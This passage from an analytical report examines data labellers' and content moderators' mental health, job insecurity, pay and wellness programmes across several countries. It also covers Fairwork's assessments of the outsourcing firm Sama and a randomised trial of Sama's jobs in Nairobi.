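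Interviewers found more severe PTSD symptoms among the moderators, although the average was well below a clinical level. The paper says moderators were eight times more likely to have a current mood disorder, but this is based on three moderators who had one and nobody in the other group. Eleven of the 19 moderators had experienced major depression at some point, compared with seven of the 26 others. Nobody assessed either group before they started work, so some moderators may have had depression before they took the job.

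*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) provides the best evidence from a single employer. It surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that serves the entertainment industry. About 24% had moderate to severe psychological distress, compared with 17% of students in an earlier study. The moderators' average distress score was 10.7 out of 40, more than twice the general population's 4.7. The high response rate makes the results fairly representative of that company, but perhaps not of moderators elsewhere. Over a third of the company's moderators saw distressing content less than once a month, whereas Facebook's moderators in Nairobi saw it every day.

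Moderators who saw distressing content daily scored about 4.7 points higher for distress than those who saw it less than monthly. Gauthier and colleagues, however, found no significant link between symptoms and how many hours a day people spent on such content. The two results are compatible because nearly everyone in the second study saw disturbing material regularly, typically for four hours a day or less. Daily exposure may be much worse than occasional exposure even if a third hour each day adds little harm. Distressed people may also find more of what they see distressing, which would make the effect of exposure look larger than it is.

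Gauthier and colleagues conclude that their findings "strongly implicate organizational context". Moderators who rated their employer as caring less about wellness had more depressive symptoms. But depressed people may judge their employer more harshly, and in the American group these ratings didn't predict symptoms three months later. Neither study reports separate results for demands and control, so the job-strain model is still largely untested among moderators.

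### Whether job insecurity adds to the harm

Research on other occupations suggests that fear of losing a job can damage mental health. *Fixed-term contract positions, unemployment and mental ill health*, a Danish study, cites a review that pooled earlier results. In that review, employees who felt insecure in their jobs had 1.52 times the odds of later mental ill health compared with those who felt secure (95% interval 1.35 to 1.70). At that ratio, if 20% of secure employees became ill, about 28% of insecure ones would.

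The evidence on fixed-term contracts themselves is mixed. A Finnish study of 107,828 employees, described in the Danish study, found that fixed-term staff had no more sickness absence or disability retirement due to depression than permanent staff. Smaller Swedish and American studies that asked about symptoms did find more depression. According to *Involuntary temporary work and mental health medications*, studies that followed workers in Australia and Britain found no lasting harm from temporary work, while others in Italy and the United States did.

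One likely reason is that a fixed-term contract doesn't make everyone feel insecure. An engineer on a two-year contract may expect several job offers when it ends, while a permanent employee may know that redundancies are coming. In *Association between work-related health problems and job insecurity*, temporary employees who felt more insecure had 2.41 times the odds of depression of those who felt less insecure. An investigator should therefore ask workers when their contract ends, how likely they think renewal is, and how long they could manage without pay.

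Poor mental health can also lead people into insecure work. *Factors Associated With Job Precariousness and Material Deprivation* found that people with anxiety or suicidal symptoms before the COVID-19 pandemic reported more precarious work during it. Studies can partly account for this by adjusting for symptoms measured at the start. After this adjustment in *Prepartum working conditions predict mental health symptoms 14 months postpartum*, precarious work during pregnancy still predicted mothers' later anxiety but no longer predicted depression.

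Short contracts may also increase job strain. *Prospective Associations Between Fixed-Term Contract Positions and Mental Illness Rates* notes that fixed-term employees often have less influence over decisions at work. A data worker who needs a supervisor's approval to stay employed cannot easily question a target.

Job insecurity therefore plausibly harms data workers' mental health, especially where they can wait months without pay for new work after a contract ends. But none of the studies of moderators compares people who review the same content on short and long contracts. The Nairobi claimants faced disturbing content, demanding targets and insecure jobs together, so their diagnoses don't show the effect of each.

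There is even less evidence about annotators who see no violent material. The Seattle comparison group included labellers, and some members had signs of depression or drank heavily, so a job without violent content doesn't guarantee good mental health. But the group also included customer service staff, and about half its members earned over 90,000 dollars a year, so its results are weak evidence about an annotator in Nairobi on a three-month contract.

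Annotators may also come across disturbing or intimate material without warning. This could happen to staff who labelled footage from smart glasses, for example. An investigator should ask what people saw rather than assume from the title "annotator" that the material was harmless.

### Whether wellness sessions help

"Wellness" can mean private therapy, a chat with a coach or a group game. Employers may also count software that makes images less vivid. An auditor should find out what the firm provides and then look for evidence about that measure.

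The outsourcing firm TaskUs runs one of the few programmes with published results. Licensed professionals and trained coaches teach moderators skills such as calming the body and controlling attention. The sessions take place during paid time, and 80% to 90% of staff attend. Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, followed 311 moderators for up to 16 months after they joined. On a scale from 10 to 50, the average score for secondary traumatic stress was 21.1 in the first three months and 21.2 at the end, while burnout rose slightly.

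These results are encouraging but don't show that the programme worked. The study had no comparison group, all the researchers worked for TaskUs, and the firm screens applicants for psychological resilience before hiring them. People had also been in the job for about two months on average at the first survey, so it could have missed harm from the first weeks.

Only 131 of the 311 moderators have results for the last period. The published averages imply that the other 180 started with a higher average stress score, about 21.8 compared with 20.2. Some had not worked there long enough for a third survey, but others may have left because they were struggling, and Savio and colleagues could not distinguish the two groups.

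They argue that denying some moderators support for the sake of an experiment would be unethical. A firm that can't train everyone at once could still choose at random which teams start first and compare them with the teams that are waiting. All teams should have access to ordinary counselling in the meantime.

At the company that Spence and DeMarco studied, moderators who used wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, but not significantly less general distress. About 61% of moderators said the services made them feel valued or heard, and 40% said their mental health had improved. The roughly three in ten who had at least some concern about confidentiality were considerably more distressed than the rest. This may be because mistrust keeps people from speaking openly, or because distressed people worry more about who will find out.

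Meta says moderators can blur graphic content or view it in black and white. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues tested both options in a simulated moderation task in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (2026). They randomly assigned 309 people to see blurred, black-and-white or normal images. All three groups became similarly anxious and had similar numbers of unwanted memories. In a second experiment, 365 people chose a format. Those who chose blurred or black-and-white images mostly believed it had helped, but their mood and anxiety were no better than those of the other participants.

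The participants saw only 32 still images and few had been moderators, so the tools might still help a moderator who watches videos all day. Lewitzka and colleagues also describe an earlier trial with working moderators, in which grey images improved positive mood, blurring reduced it and neither changed negative mood. Their second experiment suggests that asking users whether a wellness measure helped is not enough to judge it.

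Contract workers may not get the same care as permanent staff. *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes a moderator who had to ask full-time colleagues for money to see her psychiatrist. Other moderators avoided counsellors because they feared traumatising them too. One study found lower distress among moderators who talked to colleagues, which is a good reason to make sure an NDA allows this.

An auditor should check four points about any programme:

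- **Pay and targets.** The session should count as working time, and the day's target should fall accordingly. If a worker normally has to label 50 images an hour, an hour of counselling should reduce her target by 50.
- **Independence.** The auditor should ask who employs the counsellor and what managers can learn about individuals. Grace distrusted Sama's counsellors for being too close to managers.
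- **Treatment.** Coaches can teach relaxation, but someone with PTSD needs a qualified clinician.
- **Access after leaving.** Support should continue while a worker is on the bench and after the job ends. Kanyanya's patients were still unwell about a year later.

### How to measure strain responsibly

| Questionnaire | What it measures | Score to look for |
|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | Depression in the past two weeks | 10 or more out of 27 |
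| PDS-5 | PTSD symptoms in the past two weeks | 28 or more out of 80 |
| CORE-10 | General distress in the past week | 13 or more out of 40 may indicate depression |
| ProQOL | Secondary traumatic stress and burnout in the past 30 days | 23 or more out of 50 on either scale is at least moderate |

A score above the cut-off is a reason to offer a proper assessment, and a report should call it "probable depression" or "probable PTSD". None of these questionnaires measures job strain, so the survey also needs questions about workload and control, such as whether workers can pause after a disturbing item.

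The investigator should record what type of material each person worked on and for how long, along with their weekly hours and night shifts, which can themselves affect mood and sleep. Workers can tick categories of content and need not describe the worst thing they saw. The survey should also cover each person's contract history and how likely they think renewal is.

Surveys of moderators' mental health need a local comparison group. *Prevalence and factors associated with depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder* reviewed studies of health workers in sub-Saharan Africa and found rates of PTSD symptoms from 11.7% to 78.3%. In one Nigerian study, 52.6% of health workers had these symptoms, but so did 42.8% of the general population. A rate of 50% among moderators in Nairobi would be hard to interpret without results from a similar group, for example call-centre staff in the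 same building who took the same questionnaire.

Some of these questionnaires ask about self-harm, and in an anonymous survey the researcher can't find out who needs help. Before the survey starts, the researcher should arrange referrals to a clinic independent of the employer, and list the clinic's contact details at the beginning and end of the questionnaire. Interviewers also need a plan for someone in immediate danger, and should tell participants beforehand when they would have to break confidentiality.

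Ideally, researchers take the first measurement before the worker sees any disturbing material. Later measurements should include people who have left, so researchers need a private phone number or email address for each worker, which the employer should not see. It also helps to record when each job ended and whether the person has found another, because unemployment can affect the scores.

To separate the effects of content and insecurity, a researcher could compare four groups with similar hours and targets. These average depression scores are invented:

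| | Contract with over six months left | Contract with under three months left |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators without disturbing material | 6 | 8 |
| Moderators | 9 | 11 |

Here, moderators score three points higher than annotators, and people whose contracts end soon score two points higher in both jobs. If moderators whose contracts end soon scored 14 instead of 11, the combined effect would be larger than the sum of the two separate effects. People with poor mental health may be more likely to be on short contracts, so the researcher should measure everyone again after the renewal decisions. If scores fall among moderators who get another year while their queues and targets stay the same, insecurity probably contributed to their strain.

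## Conditions in other countries and on data-work platforms

Some of the firms in the Kenyan studies also operate elsewhere. Teleperformance, for example, has employed moderators in Colombia and Ghana. Contracts there may differ from those in Nairobi because wages and labour law vary between countries. Many data workers have no employer at all. The evidence from outside Kenya is also weaker, since most of it is what workers told researchers or journalists, without contracts or payslips to check it against.

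The broadest study of outsourced moderators and labellers is *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) by Equidem, a human rights organisation that investigates labour abuses in supply chains. Equidem interviewed 113 workers between August and October 2024, according to Altiorem's summary of the study, *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*. Their employers' clients included Meta (42 workers), TikTok's owner ByteDance (24) and OpenAI (17).

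Equidem says it covered Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. Altiorem leaves Ghana off its list but describes a worker there. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* mentions an Equidem survey of 76 workers in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya. If those 76 workers belong to the same sample, the other 37 would be from the Philippines. Like the Kenyan surveys, these interviews can't show how common a practice is.

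Firms hired some of these workers on short contracts, project by project or without any contract, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Migrant data workers employed by third party cos for multinational tech firms*. In IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* (2025), Equidem investigator Eiffel Abedin also reports unpaid overtime, compulsory unpaid training and "forced periods of unpaid unemployment". These periods resemble the bench at Sama, but some of the 113 workers were in Kenya, so Abedin's account doesn't show that the practice exists in other countries. Abedin also mentions working days of 18 to 20 hours, but doesn't say how many people worked them or how often.

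Two of the clients replied. Meta said it requires its contractors to provide on-site support from trained practitioners around the clock, and OpenAI said it had investigated and found no evidence for the claims (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2025).

### Colombia

Moderators who reviewed TikTok videos in Bogotá described their jobs in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Behind TikTok's boom* (2022). One of them, Álvaro, worked from 6 am to 3 pm with two hours of breaks. His basic salary was 1.2 million pesos a month, slightly above the legal minimum. Moderators could earn a monthly bonus of up to a quarter of their salary, but could lose it by missing a target or returning late from a break.

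The moderators worked for Teleperformance, whose chief executive called the criticism unfair and unsubstantiated, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Teleperformance signs historic agreement allowing Colombian workers to unionise* (2023). Workers also said the company could take weeks to approve mental health support.

The published figures don't quite show that the targets are impossible to meet. Álvaro had to review 900 videos a day at about 15 seconds each, which would take 3 hours and 45 minutes of a seven-hour working day. A Colombian moderator told Equidem of 700 to 1,000 cases per shift at 7 to 12 seconds each. Even 1,000 cases at 12 seconds would take only 3 hours and 20 minutes. Moderators may spend the rest of the shift recording decisions, waiting for videos to load or reviewing cases a second time. An investigator would need a task log to find out, because the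 seconds per item aren't enough to judge a target.

### Ghana

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) and the *Guardian* revealed that, after the Kenyan lawsuits, Meta moved moderation work to a Teleperformance operation in Ghana and kept the location secret. Workers there alleged low pay, punishing targets and surveillance. According to GIZ, about 150 moderators in Ghana have raised complaints, some about unfair dismissal.

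The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) put the basic wage at £65 a month. Teleperformance said its basic pay was more than double the minimum wage. Both statements can be true if the legal minimum is below £32.50 a month, which shows why a multiple of the minimum wage is a poor guide to whether people can live on their pay.

Bonuses seem to make up a far larger share of pay in Ghana than in the Kenyan contracts, which capped them at 20% of salary. One Ghanaian worker told Equidem that his bonus made up 72% of his income. At that share, a worker with a basic wage of £65 would earn about £232 in a good month, but would lose £167 of it if she missed every target. Her income would be unpredictable even if her job were permanent and full-time. Equidem recommends that bonuses make up no more than 25% of total pay.

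### The Philippines and its neighbours

GIZ's report covers Africa, South Asia and South-east Asia. The Aapti Institute interviewed 38 experts for it and held a consultation on each region, but did not survey workers. GIZ's Gig Economy Initiative, which commissioned the report, advocates for better conditions for platform workers.

The experts included leaders of the Data Labelers Association and the African Content Moderators Union, as well as someone from TechEquity, which co-published the American survey described below. GIZ also takes many of its details about working conditions from Equidem, so when findings in the two reports match, an investigator should check whether they come from the same interviews.

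GIZ, citing Equidem, describes team targets in the Philippines under which the whole team can lose days off and holidays if one person misses a target. A worker with a fixed roster therefore can't rely on her free time, even if she meets her own target. The practice also gives colleagues a reason to pressure one another, which may discourage complaints.

In Indonesia, participants told GIZ that wellness breaks lowered workers' productivity scores or that workers had to make up the time with unpaid overtime. Participants from the region also said that governments often put the growth of the AI industry ahead of labour protection.

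Evidence on pay in the Philippines comes mainly from platform work. Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* cites a 2025 investigation by the magazine *Equal Times*. In that investigation, workers who labelled data for Google's self-driving car division through Scale AI reported pay below the legal minimum, with no health insurance or paid leave.

Scale AI replied that contributors to its platform Remotasks are independent contractors who choose when to work, and that its safeguards keep earnings at or above the local minimum wage. The two accounts may differ because they use different counts of working hours. A worker who earns the minimum wage for four hours of tasks but spends another two hours looking for them averages two thirds of the minimum wage over the six hours.

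### Madagascar

Tubaro and colleagues studied data work in Madagascar between 2020 and 2022. They collected 294 questionnaires from workers, interviewed 215 people, 180 of them workers, and observed four companies in the capital, Antananarivo. French public research bodies and the trade union Force Ouvrière funded the wider project. Their study is the strongest evidence on employees of outsourcing companies outside Kenya, although it predates the boom in generative AI.

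The companies got most of their orders from France. Their employees had contracts, an office and daily contact with colleagues, and earned about as much as other outsourcing staff in the area. Pay was relatively stable because large orders gave the companies some bargaining power, and projects could last a few years. But contracts were often short because foreign demand fluctuated. Wages also rose more slowly than prices, and companies often paid late. A payslip may not show late payment, so an investigator should compare its date with the payment date on the worker's bank statement.

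Some operations were entirely informal. A worker with a good reputation on an international platform took on tasks and passed them to relatives and friends, who worked in a living room or an internet café. These helpers had no employment contract or platform account of their own, so surveys of companies or registered platform users would miss them.

### The United States

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of American data workers by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. They collected 160 responses between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of the respondents. They recruited through social media and worker networks, which creates the same risk of bias as in the union's Kenyan survey. AWU-CWA also has an interest in the findings because it represents some of these workers and campaigns for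 better conditions.

Respondents worked for 28 suppliers, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize. Half had been with their current supplier for a year or less. AWU-CWA and TechEquity give two different figures for the share of independent contractors, 19% and 23%.

| Status | Share of respondents | Median hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Part-time employee | 45% | $14.60 |
| Full-time employee | 36% | $21.00 |
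| Independent contractor | 19% | $20.50 |

Contractors earned nearly as much per hour as full-time employees, but American law gives them no right to a minimum wage or overtime pay. Training was unpaid for 56% of contractors, compared with 10% of full-time employees.

Across the whole sample, median pay was $15 an hour and the median week had 29 paid hours, which would come to $22,620 a year if work were available every week. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for this time. Someone with the median pay and hours who waits eight unpaid hours a week earns $435 for 37 hours, or $11.76 an hour. That is below Missouri's minimum wage at the time, $13.75, although the official rate of $15 is above it.

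Time limits can reduce pay further. One Telus worker said he was paid only for the estimated length of a task. If he needed ten minutes to review a video estimated at five, he effectively earned half his hourly rate.

Many respondents nevertheless liked the work because they could do it from home and arrange it around an illness or childcare. A survey should therefore ask whether people could choose their hours and whether work was available during those hours. Employers expected 85% of the sample to be on call when no tasks were available.

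AWU-CWA and TechEquity conclude that American data workers face conditions similar to those in poorer countries. The comparison is convincing for unpaid waiting and insecure jobs, but the survey didn't include workers abroad, and American hourly rates are many times higher than those in Kenya. Even so, a quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and only 23% had health insurance through their employer.

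Eleven data workers took part in *Unveiling The Invisible Lives of TikTok Data Workers in London* (Data Workers' Inquiry, 2026), which was completed before TikTok's mass layoffs of safety staff in August 2025. TikTok had earlier told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that automated systems removed 80% of the content that broke its rules. Moderators in a rich country can therefore also lose their jobs when a company automates or reorganises the work.

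### Contracts that end and accounts that close

Platform workers can lose access overnight, whereas outsourcing employees usually know when their contracts end, even if they don't know whether the firm will renew them. Joan Kinyua of the Data Labelers Association told Kalia, in *Data Work Under Big Tech Is A Form Of Modern Slavery*, that a platform closed her account for breaking guidelines she hadn't known about. She received no money, and nobody answered her appeals. In 2024, Remotasks shut down in Kenya and left many other people without an income.

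In the American survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those were not paid during the suspension. One worker on Outlier, another Scale AI platform, regained access after three months only because a manager intervened. The worker concluded that software had flagged the account without good reason. An investigator should record the explanation the platform gave, any money left in the account and whether a person reviewed the appeal.

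Platforms can also restrict work by nationality. When Tubaro and colleagues interviewed Venezuelan workers, one platform was limiting them to 10% of the tasks in international projects, so a worker could keep her account and still lose most of her work. The platform partly blamed poor quality, which the researchers attribute to unreliable electricity, slow internet and old computers.

### Rostered shifts and hours spent waiting

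Outlier promises flexible work with no minimum hours. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Ciraolo, 2026) describes a study of 35 Outlier workers in Europe by the research group DiPLab and Reversing.Works, a collective that does technical research to support union action. Outlier releases tasks in batches that several people see at once, and whoever clicks first gets the task. Workers don't know when the next batch will appear, and they aren't paid while they wait.

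Tasks usually had a limit of about 20 minutes, and workers who exceeded it received half pay. Workers earned about 1,200 euros a month on average, around 30% less than the cost of living. The researchers also identified 16 programs that Outlier used to track its workers. Some of the data from these programs may show how long people were logged in without a task, so European workers who want to prove their waiting time could ask for it in a subject access request.

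Hourly pay alone is a poor measure of platform work because it leaves out how many hours people work. For *Data Work in Egypt* (2025), Raymond, Neveux and colleagues collected 639 complete responses in 2024 from people in Egypt on the platforms Microworkers and Clickworker. On average they earned $1.22 an hour, which matches Sama's 2025 pay floor in Kenya. But they spent only 12.3 hours a week on platforms and earned about $59 a month, while a full-time worker on Sama's floor earned about $238.

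Raymond and colleagues point out that $59 is less than half of Egypt's monthly minimum wage of $147, but this compares part-time earnings with a full-time wage. At 48 hours a week, the minimum wage is about $0.71 an hour, which is less than the platform workers' average hourly pay. Their main difficulty was earning enough each month, although nearly half had another job and some may not have wanted more hours.

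Earnings also varied greatly from month to month, and workers could wait a long time to be paid. One worker said that Clickworker held payments for 39 days before sending them to PayPal, and that the money then took until the start of the next month to reach a bank card. To test whether income is predictable, an investigator needs at least several months of earnings records and the dates on which the worker could spend the money.

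Companies are also combining data work with other platform jobs. In September 2025, Uber began a pilot in 12 Indian cities that lets drivers label data through its app, according to GIZ. Drivers may welcome the extra income, but the tasks could take up the only rest they get between passengers.

### Specialist AI trainers

When Tubaro and colleagues did fieldwork between 2018 and 2022, most data work consisted of simple tasks such as tagging images and transcribing speech. Since then, companies have increasingly looked for specialists who can judge difficult answers. Someone without legal training, for example, can't reliably tell whether a chatbot has misread a contract. By October 2026, demand for these specialists was surging, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). Platforms such as Mercor, Surge and Micro1 were recruiting programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists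 to train models for companies including OpenAI and Meta. No reliable count of these specialists exists, and companies still buy simpler labelling.

Pay can reach $150 an hour or more, ten times the median hourly pay in the American survey. But a lawyer who works ten hours a week at that rate on a 12-week project earns $18,000. If she gets no other project that year, she earns less than the survey's median worker would in a full year. Such work may suit someone who also has a legal practice, but not someone who has just lost a job.

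Advertised rates can also be misleading. Workers in the Outlier study remembered advertisements promising up to 30 or 40 dollars an hour, which is hard to reconcile with average earnings of 1,200 euros a month unless they had few paid hours. In the American survey, 53% of respondents said they were not paid for qualification tests, which do not guarantee work even for people who pass.

Expertise doesn't guarantee specialist work either. An American with a doctorate said a company had recruited experts in particular areas of biology, who later did the same tasks as everyone else. An investigator should ask specialists how much they earned in total over a year, how many hours they were paid for, and whether their rate fell when the tasks changed.

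### How clients spread insecurity across countries

SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinational companies, published Silva's review in March 2026. The review draws on media reports, union statements and company publications. SOMO had already urged competition authorities to block Meta's investment in Scale AI, so it was not neutral. The review found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together used at least 30 data-work suppliers. Amazon used 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft each used 15.

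A single client can account for 14% to 48% of a supplier's revenue. In 2024, Google ended a contract that had brought in about 30% of Appen's revenue. Appen then cut at least 100 direct employees, and nobody knows how many independent workers lost income. A year earlier, American workers on the contract had won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google said it ended the contract to improve efficiency, and the timing alone doesn't show that the pay rise was the reason.

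Workers can also lose their jobs because of a deal between two other companies. In June 2025, Meta announced that it would buy 49% of Scale AI. Google, which reportedly provided about 20% of Scale AI's revenue, quickly decided to stop using the company, apparently to protect its data and plans from Meta. A month later, Scale AI announced that it was cutting 200 employees and 500 contractors. It told SOMO that no evidence linked Meta's investment to its contributors' earnings or opportunities.

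These cases resemble Meta's withdrawal from Sama and are good evidence that clients' decisions affect jobs in many countries. They are weaker evidence for the claim in SOMO's title that large technology companies set unfair terms, because the review didn't examine the companies' contracts with suppliers.

### The five tests compared

A dash means that there is no reliable evidence specific to that group.

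| Setting | Evidence | Duration | Hours | Availability | Pay | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia, outsourced moderators | Press and NGO interviews, 2022–24 | — | Seven a day for one moderator | Fixed day shift for one moderator | Basic pay near the legal minimum | Slow access to support |
| Ghana, outsourced moderators | Press and NGO interviews, 2024–25 | Complaints of unfair dismissal | — | — | £65 a month before bonuses | Trauma alleged |
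| Philippines, moderators and labellers | NGO interviews and press reports, 2024–25 | — | — | Teams can lose days off | Some labellers report less than the minimum | — |
| Madagascar, outsourcing employees | 294 questionnaires and 180 worker interviews, 2020–22 | Often short contracts | — | — | Similar to other outsourcing jobs, often late | — |
| United States, employees and contractors | 160 questionnaires, 2025 | Median of one year with the employer | Median of 29 paid hours a week | 85% on call between tasks | Median of $15 an hour | 62% have no mental health support |
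| Egypt, platform workers | 639 questionnaires, 2024 | — | Average of 12.3 a week | 15% work every day of the week | About $59 a month | — |
| Europe, Outlier workers | 35 interviews, published 2026 | — | Unpaid waiting | Tasks appear without notice | About €1,200 a month | — |
| Specialist AI trainers | Press report, 2026 | Insecure | — | — | Up to $150 an hour or more | — |

### Which Kenyan findings apply elsewhere

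Unpaid working time recurs most clearly. Employees may not be paid for overtime or training, and platform workers may not be paid for waiting or qualification tests. Dependence on a few large clients also recurs, and losing one can end work in several countries at once.

Contract length depends heavily on the firm, even within one country. In the survey by Pidoux and colleagues, nearly all the contracts shorter than three months came from Sama. Kinyua had medical cover at Sama but later worked for CloudFactory, another firm in Kenya, on monthly contracts without it.

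National law largely determines who has a right to a minimum wage, sick pay or severance. GIZ's experts said that platforms in South Asia commonly classify data workers as independent contractors, which excludes them from such protections. Egypt's 2025 labour law doesn't explicitly recognise platform work. Two people who label the same images for the same client can therefore have very different rights, depending on where they live and how their contract classifies them.

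The task affects pay, health risks and the need for night shifts. Specialists can charge more because fewer people can do their work, and moderators are more likely to see disturbing material. The studies from other countries contain little about night shifts or notice of roster changes, so an investigator in those countries would have to collect rosters and ask about recent shifts before drawing any conclusion from the Kenyan evidence.

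## Whether employers' reforms hold, and who can enforce them

Over two rounds of assessment, Sama made or promised 46 changes to its working conditions. Some reached workers, but for others there was evidence only in a policy document. The firm was winding down by November 2026, so it is unlikely to carry out the rest. Its record is still the best available evidence of whether an outsourcing firm's reforms last.

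### How the ten-point score works

Fairwork scores companies on five principles: pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Each principle is worth two points, and a company can earn the second only if it has earned the first. The first point for pay requires at least the minimum wage for every hour worked, so a firm that paid a living wage for contracted hours but nothing for overtime could not earn either point.

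Fairwork awards a point only when it has enough evidence that a company meets the standard, so a missing point doesn't prove a breach. The company may have met the standard without showing that it did. Anyone using a score should read the explanation for each point before accusing a company.

| Threshold | First finding, 2023 | Final score, 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage | 0 | 1 | 1 |
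| Living wage | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Safe conditions | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Paid leave and safety net | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Decent contracts | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Secure employment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Management, two points | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Representation, two points | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 5 | 3 |

### From 0 to 5, then to 3

Sama invited the first assessment and did not pay for it. In August 2023, the researchers told Sama that it appeared to meet none of the standards. By December, it had committed to 24 changes and had scored five points.

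Four months is too short to see whether a new contract policy works. Cant and colleagues recognised this problem when they assessed bullying and management culture, and withheld those points until a follow-up study. But they gave Sama a point for job security on the basis of a new contract policy.

Under its contract policy, Sama promised workers on long projects contracts of at least a year. If the client had no right to end or reduce its order early, the contract could run to the end of the order instead, unless senior managers had good reason to think the work would run out. A one-year minimum would have made Sama bear some of the risk that a client might leave. Two years later, Fairwork found that Sama had tied contracts to the length of projects but had not made one year the default.

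In 2025, Fairwork could not confirm seven of the 24 commitments. The 2023 list describes the overtime policy as "updated" to include time off in place of overtime pay, but the 2025 list includes the same provision as a new change that fulfils the old commitment. A buyer who relied on the 2023 list may have wrongly believed for two years that the provision was already in place.

Sama's fall from 5 to 3 doesn't directly measure how much conditions changed, because Fairwork's assessment had changed too. Fairwork had become stricter about promises and now gave points only for existing policies and practices, or for commitments that had led to concrete improvements. It also had less access than in 2023, when researchers could visit the delivery centres. Some conditions had improved, including the link between contracts and projects. Sama lost one point because its living-wage calculation left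 out dependants' food, and apparently the other because casual workers had no paid leave or health insurance.

Even under the stricter rule, Fairwork accepted a promise, Sama's rewritten overtime policy, as enough for the minimum-wage point. An auditor should treat that point as provisional until payslips show the extra pay.

The salary floor needs the same check. Sama set it at 30,805 shillings in August 2025, but Grace, the night-shift worker, told Arends that she earned 30,000 before tax in 2026. She may have rounded the figure, and one payslip would show her exact salary.

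Totals are also a poor way to choose between suppliers. Fairwork (2025) gave Appen 4 out of 10 after 15 changes, and credited it with paying the minimum wage, acting against unfair management and promoting collective worker voice. Sama's three points were for pay, safety and contracts. A buyer worried about short contracts would learn little from comparing the two totals. An auditor should also note which version of the standards a score uses, because one version of the Fairwork principles uses the phrase "secure and continuous work", while the 2025 Sama assessment uses "secure employment".

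### How to tell a changed policy from a changed practice

At Sama, the gap between policy and practice was widest on workers' ability to speak up. The firm introduced a policy on freedom of association and explained it to new staff, but workers told Fairwork that managers answered requests for higher pay or shorter hours with, "You have a choice; you can quit." Sama had recognised no independent workers' body and taken no steps towards a collective agreement. In 2023 it had argued that Kenyan and Ugandan law limited what an employer could say about unions. Staff also feared losing their jobs if they organised, which such limits wouldn't explain.

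A short contract can prevent workers from using a right even when the employer follows its own policy. Sama offered three months' paid maternity leave, but workers told Cant and colleagues that some women lost their jobs or went on the bench shortly before their due date and so did not qualify. Sama then created a way to report a pregnancy without telling a line manager. That would help if a manager's prejudice was the cause, but not if the contract had expired.

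| Reform | Evidence of the policy | Evidence of the practice |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints don't affect renewal | Written safeguard | Renewal rates of people who did and didn't complain, at similar scores |
| Maternity leave | Leave policy | Contract end dates and renewals of pregnant staff |
| All compulsory time is paid | Overtime policy | Payslips from weeks with meetings and rework |
| Freedom of association | Policy and training slides | A recognised union, and members who still have jobs |
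| No bullying | Training records | Interviews away from the workplace, repeated after a year |

Observation alone is unreliable. During the 2023 visit, one worker told the researchers that managers usually shouted but weren't doing so because the research team was there.

### The employers' case

In Sama's defence, it offered formal jobs in a country with few of them. Informal work made up 83.6% of Kenyan employment in 2018, according to *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*, a trial summary from the research network J-PAL. Sama's fixed-term staff had private health insurance and paid annual, sick, maternity and paternity leave. In 2025 it paid above the legal minimum and on time. Mukisa, a worker who badly wanted a longer contract, still called the firm "one of the best" for learning and development.

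The firm could also refuse harmful work. In 2022 it set up an "ethics guild" to review new projects, and it turned some down as a result. But an outsourcing firm can't control how much data its clients want. If it alone offers long contracts, its costs are higher than its competitors' and it may lose the next order.

This defence is more convincing about the volume of work than about matters the firm controls. Sama's senior managers told Cant and colleagues that they had not known how common one-month contracts were. That may be true, but no client prevented them from checking. Uncertain demand also doesn't explain why making a complaint should put a worker's contract renewal at risk.

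### A randomised trial of Sama's jobs

The best evidence for the employers' case comes from Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021), in *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*. They worked with Sama and randomly divided 1,115 eligible applicants to its ten-day training course into three groups:

- 281 people received neither training nor a job referral.
- 286 received training but could not apply for a job at Sama.
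- 548 received training and a referral to Sama, where they still had to pass the usual selection.

The applicants were aged 18 to 35, came from low-income areas and had little or no formal work experience. The first survey began in April 2017, and the last took place about two and a half years after each person joined. Because referrals were assigned at random, later differences between the groups are unlikely to reflect differences in ambition or education.

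| Result at the last survey | No training or referral | Effect of training and referral |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly earnings | 13,440 shillings | 4,973 more (37%) |
| Unemployment | 30% | 10 percentage points lower |
| Weekly hours | 27.3 | 6 more (22%) |

Women in the referral group earned 60% more than women in the control group, while the gain for men was 26%. The referral group was also more satisfied with life and had more savings. Training alone had no clear effect on earnings or employment by the last survey.

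Only half of the referral group ever worked at Sama. If the referral helped only those people, the gain per person was about 4,973 ÷ 0.5, or roughly 9,900 shillings a month. Much of the increase came from working more hours. Earnings rose by 37% and hours by 22%, so average hourly earnings rose by only about 12% (1.37 ÷ 1.22).

The earnings gap between the two trained groups was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08), although the difference in unemployment was. The trial therefore provides stronger evidence for the combined effect of training and a referral than for extra earnings from the referral alone.

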